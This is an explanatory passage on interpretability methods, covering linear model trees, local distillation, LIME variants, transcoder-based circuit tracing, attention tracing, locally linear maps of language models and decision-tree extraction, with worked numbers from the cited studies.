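*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, the range of inputs the surrogate is meant to describe. Reducing coverage allows a more faithful model of the same complexity or a simpler one of the same fidelity. At the extreme, a linear model can be almost perfect on a region so small that the model is useless for any other case.

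They demonstrated this with a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They drew circles of different sizes around one chosen point and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs within each. Agreement with the network generally rose as the circle shrank. The weight on one of the two features was positive in the largest circle but negative in the smaller ones. A statement such as "this feature raises the score" therefore means little unless it specifies the region where it applies.

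A linear model tree chooses the regions automatically. It fits a linear model to the teacher's outputs, then finds a yes-or-no question that divides the inputs into two groups, each better described by its own linear model. It repeats this within each group until further splits improve the fit too little. Herbinger and colleagues compared four algorithms of this kind on artificial data with known interactions.

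In one task, the slope of a feature x₂ was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on a yes-or-no feature and on whether x₁ was above its average. A single linear model must use the average slope of 4, which gives an R² of only about 0.18. Four linear models describe the function exactly. When the teacher was a boosted-tree model rather than a neural network, two of the algorithms, SLIM and GUIDE, produced four regions in every run at the setting Herbinger and colleagues examined most closely. The other two, MOB and CTree, tended to split on x₂ itself and produced more regions, with lower fidelity.

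Trees handle gradual interactions less well. Another task used the function x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the slope of x₂ changes smoothly with x₃. The best single linear model has an R² of 0.85. If the range of x₃ is cut into equal parts and each part gets its own linear model, the remaining error falls to a quarter each time the number of parts doubles. The R² should then be about 0.963 with two parts and 0.999 with sixteen, and Herbinger and colleagues measured almost exactly these values. Adding the product term x₂x₃ to a single linear model would have been enough, and they recommend considering models such as GA2M for such data.

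The same reasoning applies to the language examples. Verb agreement needs two regions, one for "of" and one for "that". A contract on a standard form needs ten, one for each service the question might name. Parity on ten features would need 512 regions, and an algorithm that adds one split at a time would probably never find them, because the first split brings no improvement. In each case, someone has to supply the features that the splits use, which is the main difficulty in ordinary text.

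### A new linear model for every case

Local distillation, the method of Craig and colleagues, fits a separate linear model for each case it predicts. A training case counts more in the fit if the teacher's prediction for it is close to the teacher's prediction for the new case. Two cars are therefore neighbours if the teacher predicts similar fuel economy for them, even if they differ in weight and engine size.

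If the teacher fails the cross-validation check, the method uses one global linear model for all cases. Otherwise, it runs the teacher f on the new case x* and gives each training case xⱼ a weight proportional to

exp(−(f(xⱼ) − f(x*))² / σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the teacher's predictions. Suppose those predictions are house prices with a standard deviation of 60,000. A house that the teacher values the same as the new one has a relative weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.37 for a house valued 60,000 higher and to 0.02 for one valued 120,000 higher.

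The method then fits a penalised linear model to the true answers, using these weights. It adds one artificial training case, the anchor, which has the features of the new case and the teacher's prediction as its answer. The anchor pulls the local model towards the teacher's prediction for the new case. Its weight is μ/√n, where μ is the ratio of the two models' cross-validated errors (2.03 for the car data) and n is the effective number of training cases, which is smaller when only a few have much weight. For the cars, n was typically 141, so the anchor had about a sixth of the weight of all the training cars together.

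The teacher for these data was TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables. On the test cars, the mean squared error was 10.81 for the global linear model, 5.25 for TabPFN and 5.59 for local distillation. The local models therefore recovered 94 per cent of the teacher's improvement over the global model. In the local models, the number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, and engine displacement was useful only for some cars. The global model gave both features a weight of zero.

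Craig and colleagues repeated the comparison on 17 benchmark tables with 159 to 4,177 rows and 5 to 51 features. With TabPFN as the teacher, local distillation beat the global linear model on all of them, by a median of 0.11 in R². It recovered a median of 94 per cent of the teacher's improvement, and on 14 tables its R² was within 0.02 of the teacher's. This is strong evidence for data in tables, and it is broader than most evidence on linear students.

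A sparse local model can still depend on chance details of the data. To check, Craig and colleagues refit each local model 100 times with a little random noise in the objective and count how often each feature keeps a non-zero weight. For one car, the model used seven of the eight features. Weight and model year remained in every refit, but cylinders remained in 75 per cent and horsepower in 70 per cent, which makes those two less trustworthy.

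The check matters more when there are many features. One study of breast tumours predicted the activity of the gene BRCA1 from 17,322 other genes. The typical local model selected 94 genes, but only about 15 of them remained in more than 90 per cent of the refits. Local distillation was as accurate as its teacher (R² of 0.670 against 0.666) and more accurate than the global model (0.579). The refits save computing time by keeping the teacher's predictions and the case weights fixed, so they cannot test whether retraining the teacher would change the local models.

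To reach this accuracy, the student has to run alongside the teacher, because its weights and anchor both depend on the teacher's prediction for the new case. An analyst who has the local model's answer therefore already has the teacher's, which is usually slightly better. She gains a short formula for each case, which makes 157 formulas for the test cars alone. Craig and colleagues make these easier to survey by clustering the cars into three groups with similar weights.

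### How far local linear fits fall short

LIME weights its altered copies of an input by their distance from the original, usually over a fairly broad neighbourhood. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) measured how much fidelity LIME loses by comparing it with LEMON and their own method, HF-LIME. LEMON also fits a linear model but draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood. HF-LIME uses LEMON's sampling but fits a piecewise linear model that can include interactions between features.

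The table gives the typical error in reproducing a neural network's predicted probabilities on a data set about wine with 13 features.

| Width of neighbourhood | LIME (linear) | LEMON (linear, better sampling) | HF-LIME (non-linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

In the smallest neighbourhood, a linear model is as good as a non-linear one if the sampling is right. At a width of 0.5, the linear model already has almost three times the error. In the widest neighbourhood, LIME's error is greater than 0.5, the largest error possible from always answering 0.5. LIME's default width for these data is about 2.7, which Shrestha and colleagues say is too wide to count as local.

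Across five data sets and three kinds of classifier, LEMON's error was 47 per cent lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32 per cent lower than LEMON's. So poor sampling caused more of LIME's error than the restriction to linear models did, but the restriction still added a substantial amount. With 32 features and the default width, however, HF-LIME's error in reproducing a neural network was 0.287, higher than LEMON's 0.228. HF-LIME's bends and interactions also give the reader more to interpret than one weight per feature.

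### What counts as close to a long text?

All the evidence for linear model trees and local distillation, and Shrestha and colleagues' evidence on LIME, comes from tables or artificial data with a fixed list of features. An analyst can change a car's weight by one per cent and get a slightly different car, but words can't be changed by small amounts, and replacing one can reverse the answer. If the question about a contract names service 7 instead of service 3, only one word in 1,000 changes, but the answer now comes from a different line, so no single local model of the fees is right for both texts. Conversely, two contracts with the same terms may share few phrases.

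Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows, which Craig and colleagues give as a reason for not using distances. If texts had 1,000 independent, evenly balanced yes-or-no features, two random texts would differ in between 469 and 531 of them about 95 per cent of the time, so almost all pairs of texts would be about equally far apart. Real words are correlated, which makes the problem less extreme, but a collection of natural texts will still contain few close neighbours of any long document.

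Making neighbours by masking words creates a different problem. To measure an interaction between two distant words, the analyst needs some copies in which both are missing. Masking 5 per cent of the words at random keeps the copies readable, but only one in 400 lacks both words. Masking half of the words raises that share to a quarter, but then none of the copies is close to the original in any ordinary sense.

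Local distillation avoids both problems because it measures similarity by one number per text, the teacher's prediction. But texts can have the same answer for different reasons. Suppose the teacher answers 50 for a text that asks about service 3. Its neighbours will include texts that ask about service 7 or service 1, where that service costs 50. If all the services are equally common in the questions, the local model will spread its weight roughly evenly over the ten fees, as the global model did. The anchor will still pull its prediction towards 50, so the answer may well be right even though the weights don't show which line it came from. Comparing only questions about the same service would solve this, but the analyst would first have to know that the service named in the question determines which line matters.

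## Does it help to replace parts inside the network instead of the whole?

An analyst could train a readable student to replace some of the teacher's layers, rather than the whole teacher, and leave the rest of the network in place. For example, a network that answers questions about a contract correctly has somehow located the relevant line, so she could look for that step inside the network.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. If a contract is followed by a question about a fee on its first page, the attention layers have to move information about the fee to the end of the text, where the network produces its answer.

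### Readable stand-ins for feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer is hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which are wider layers trained to imitate a feed-forward layer while keeping most of their units at zero. Because a transcoder has many units and only a few are active at once, a unit can often represent something a person can name. Researchers call such units features.

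At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders for an 18-layer test model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. If x is the list of internal values at one position, a feature's activation is

a = w · x if w · x is above the feature's threshold, and 0 otherwise

A weighted sum of the feature activations then approximates the feed-forward layer's output. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature can help approximate the outputs of its own layer and every later layer. Training minimises the squared difference between the approximate and original outputs, plus a penalty that limits how many features are active, much as in the linear student's objective.

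To test the features, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model and left its attention layers unchanged. With 10 million features, the replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. They tested only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so agreement on ordinary text could be quite different.

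The features also leave part of each layer unexplained. The normalised error in reproducing the feed-forward outputs was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model, and 21.7 per cent for Haiku with 30 million features. Since each layer works on the output of the layers before it, these errors can build up. On unusual text, they can hide the whole computation. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused it. Almost everything the method found at the scrambled words was error, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal.

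### Exact on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore study one prompt at a time, using what they call a local replacement model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this model adds the missing error back at each layer, which restores the original outputs. It also holds fixed the attention weights the network computed for that prompt and the divisors the network uses to rescale its internal values. The model matches the original network exactly on that prompt only because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

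With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of earlier features' activations, each multiplied by a weight. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already pointed out that, for a given input, transcoders and the information that attention moves form a strictly linear graph without any approximation. A reader can follow such a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer. For example, when Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three main paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for the first letter of each word to a feature for saying "DAG".

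These graphs are large. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections between them. Removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. For another acronym prompt, a graph of 27 nodes had a completeness score of 0.58, one of 55 nodes 0.70, and one of 236 nodes 0.87. The same trade-off between simplicity and fidelity applies to a linear student, but each of these graphs covers only a single prediction.

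An analyst can test an individual step by changing a feature inside the original network. Ameisen and colleagues switched features off and measured how much later features changed. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, which is good evidence that the graphs often describe real connections. One layer after a change, the effects in the local replacement model and the original network pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

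A transcoder can also match a network's outputs without following the same steps. For example, if a network infers "Denmark" from "Copenhagen" and then "Danish" from "Denmark", a cross-layer transcoder could connect "Copenhagen" directly to "Danish" and still match every output. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this in a toy model made of yes-or-no operations, where the true steps are known. The transcoders replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps. Common penalties that limit the number of active features could encourage this, so a graph that is easier to read may be less accurate.

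### The missing step

Holding attention fixed removes the step that matters most for long-distance dependencies. Take a contract with three fees of 5, 9 and 10 and a question about the third. Suppose that, in reading the fees, attention gives weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96 to the three lines. Then the value it carries to the end of the text is

0.02 × 5 + 0.02 × 9 + 0.96 × 10 = 9.88

With the weights fixed, this is a linear formula in the fees. It correctly shows that the answer depends almost entirely on the third line, but not why that line gets most of the attention weight. If the question named the first service instead, the network would compute new weights, perhaps 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and obtain 5.18, while the old formula would still give 9.88.

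The verb-agreement rule becomes linear in the same way. Once the word is fixed as "of", the verb agrees with the first noun, and a single weight captures the rule exactly. But fixing the word removes the choice between the nouns, which the linear student could not learn.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report many prompts for which it makes their graphs "essentially useless". In one, Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this output came from the earlier "Sally", but it omits the connection with "Aunt" that explains why the model attended to that word. In another, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces its answer, "B", to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right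 year.

### Explaining where attention looks

Four months later, many of the same researchers addressed this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the way a transformer calculates attention. Each attention layer has several heads. In the standard design, each head scores every earlier position by multiplying that position's key with the current position's query, both of which are weighted sums of internal values. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the internal values at a position as a sum of a few features plus an error. Apart from terms for constants and errors, the score is then

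score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ Wᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier one, and Wᵢⱼ is a weight that comes from the head's parameters. The sum runs over all pairs of features. In the contract, suppose a feature for "asks about service 3" has an activation of 2 at the question, a feature for "fee of service 3" has an activation of 1 on the third line, and their weight is 2. The score for that line is 4. If the other two lines score 0, the softmax function, which converts scores into weights that add up to 1, gives about 0.96 to the third line and 0.02 to each of the others.

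Every term in the score is a product of two features, a second-order interaction that a linear student lacks. An n-gram student needs a separate weight for each pair of words at each pair of positions. An attention head can apply the same table of weights to every pair of positions, so the weights it learned for a question and a fee still apply when the fee is on another page.

Kamath and colleagues found that Haiku completes the "Aunt Sally" prompt in two stages. First, some heads copy information from "Aunt" to the next word, "Sally", which then carries a feature for being the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle name feature from the attention score calculation in the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical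 names for aunts.

In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to a feature that marks correct answers. Weakening it on option B and adding it to option A or C changed Haiku's choice. Reconstruction errors hid the earlier steps, so it is still unclear how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

In a third case, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads responded when the object and the colour matched, and another when they did not. Unexpectedly, Haiku apparently did not work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the calculation of these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads distinguished correct sums (18 + 5 = 23) from incorrect ones (18 + 6 = 23), so at least part of the mechanism applies to more than one kind of question.

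These interventions are stronger evidence than a close match between outputs, but they come from a few chosen prompts and do not show how often the method succeeds. A position's score also explains only part of its attention weight, because the weight depends on the scores of other positions too. Finding out why those scores were lower still requires manual inspection. With sparse autoencoders, unlike transcoders, effects through feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so an explanation may depend more heavily on the particular prompt.

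Other researchers have tried to make attention simpler. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, called Lorsa heads, of which only a few are active at a time. According to *Llamascopium*, a software package from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, the team combined these heads with transcoders in February 2026 to replace both attention and feed-forward layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users draw the resulting graphs, which include both attention and feed-forward features, for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Kamath and colleagues had avoided replacing attention layers because errors accumulated from layer to layer until they dominated the graph, so how much error remains matters a great deal for such models.

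*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a head's computation as a weighted list of rules. A typical rule raises or lowers the activation of an output feature when feature a is followed, at any distance, by feature b. These rules resemble the list of word pairs that was too long for an n-gram student, but the head's weights indicate which pairs matter.

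Another option is to change the teacher. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a network further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Across ten graphs on simple language tasks, the retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 per cent of the effects. That leaves far less attention to explain, but the explanation describes the retrained network and may not hold for the original.

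### A linear map that changes with every text

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, holds every non-linear step fixed, including those in the feed-forward layers, without a transcoder or further training. One common step, Swish, multiplies a value x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2 that number is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Golden keeps the 0.88 and treats the step as multiplication by a constant. Golden also treats the attention weights and the divisors that rescale internal values as constants.

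All the remaining steps are linear, and multiplying them together gives one matrix Jᵢ for each token. The network's output, the list of numbers from which it predicts the next token, is then

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

where xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i. Golden tested this on several families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the typical error was about a millionth of the output's spread. In a later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reduced it to below 10⁻¹³ by calculating with more digits.

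Golden's matrices form a linear student that is exact for only one text. Being exact at a single point is easy. For example, multiplying by 3 gives the correct square of 3, but the wrong square for every other number except 0. The matrices fail even for slightly different inputs, and every new text needs new ones. Producing them requires running the teacher on that text, so they can't replace the teacher.

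The coefficients do not measure the effect of a small change in the input either. In the Swish example, the fixed coefficient is 0.88, but near x = 2 the true output rises by about 1.09 per unit of x because the multiplier also changes with x. Golden's map is designed only to reproduce the output for the current input, whereas a LIME surrogate is designed to predict how the output responds to small changes.

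The map is also large. In Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, 3,072 numbers represent each token, so each matrix has 9.4 million coefficients. A text of 1,000 tokens would need 9.4 billion coefficients, about three times the number of parameters in the network.

A few directions account for most of what the matrices do, so their structure is simpler than their size suggests. Golden translated these directions into words for the text "The bridge out of Marin is the". In the later layers, the words included "bridge", "highway" and "Golden", which fit the Golden Gate Bridge. In a pilot test, Golden applied a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to the text "Here is a painting of the", and the model Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices therefore contain information that can carry over to another text, even though they no longer match the network's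 output exactly there.

### Rules that hold for more than one input

Transcoders also have feature-to-feature weights that are the same for every prompt, so if a person could read them, one description would cover many inputs. But Ameisen and colleagues found these weights generally hard to understand, partly because many connect features that rarely occur together and partly because the weights omit the effects of attention.

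Ameisen and colleagues had more success with a closed domain, the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they kept only the features active on these sums, most of the connections made sense. For example, one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it raises the probability of answers that end in 5. This feature is an interaction term that the network had learned and the transcoder made visible. Even so, the map of addition features for the 18-layer model contains 2,931 features. They also mislabelled several features when they looked only at examples from ordinary text, and they suspect that such mistakes are more common in subjects less orderly than arithmetic.

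Boix-Adserà uses the network's internal values to extract a decision tree as a complete and much smaller student. The method assumes that the network's inputs are yes-or-no features and that the network already computes a decision tree, though in a form nobody can read. It also assumes that the linear representation property holds for every condition along the tree's branches. For example, if the tree first splits houses by whether they are in a town and then by whether they have a garden, some weighted sum of internal values must equal 1 for town houses with a garden and 0 for all others.

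The algorithm begins with conditions on one feature, such as "in a town" or "no garden". For each condition, it fits a linear model to the network's internal values and checks how well the model reproduces the condition. It discards the conditions that fit badly and extends the rest by one feature, so "in a town" leads to conditions such as "in a town with a garden" and "in a town and over fifty years old". After enough rounds, it assembles the best tree from the remaining conditions. The search can find a deep branch because the network must represent every shorter condition leading to it. The list stays manageable because the property limits the size of the weights, and a network of a given size can represent only a limited number of conditions with small weights.

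Ordinary tree-growing methods have trouble with parity because the first split brings no improvement. Boix-Adserà's algorithm avoids this problem by checking only whether the network represents a condition. If it does, the search can continue to the combinations of conditions that matter.

He proves that when all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features, the size of the tree and the size of the network's representation. For other distributions of inputs, his bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the tree's depth. The best earlier algorithm he cites, which could only query the network, took longer than polynomial time even with equally likely inputs.

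To test the method, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 yes-or-no features, five for each depth from 2 to 5. He trained a network on examples from each tree and then tried to recover the tree from the network. The table shows some of the results.

| Depth of tree | Conditions kept per round | Inputs the extracted tree classified correctly | Share of possible conditions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
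| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five trees | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five trees | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97% to 100% | 0.02% |

The search recovered the trees almost perfectly after testing a tiny fraction of the possible conditions, which supports the assumption about the networks' internal values. But Boix-Adserà had trained the networks on small trees, so a tree was certain to be a suitable student. He notes that networks can also learn functions that no small tree computes.

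The experiments suggest that distillation can succeed when the student has the same structure as the rule the network has learned, even if that rule involves many interactions. For example, a network might read a standard form with ten services and have to say whether the service named in the question costs more than 100. Under the earlier assumptions about the fees, a linear student still has an R² of only 0.1. A decision tree with twenty final branches is always right, however far apart the question and the relevant line are on the page, because it can first check which service the question names and then check that service's line.

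This works for the form because every line has a fixed meaning. A tree over words and positions would need a branch for each possible arrangement and wording of an ordinary contract. An analyst could instead build the tree from the network's internal features, as circuit tracing does with its graphs, but that tree would need the teacher in order to run, as the flood student does.
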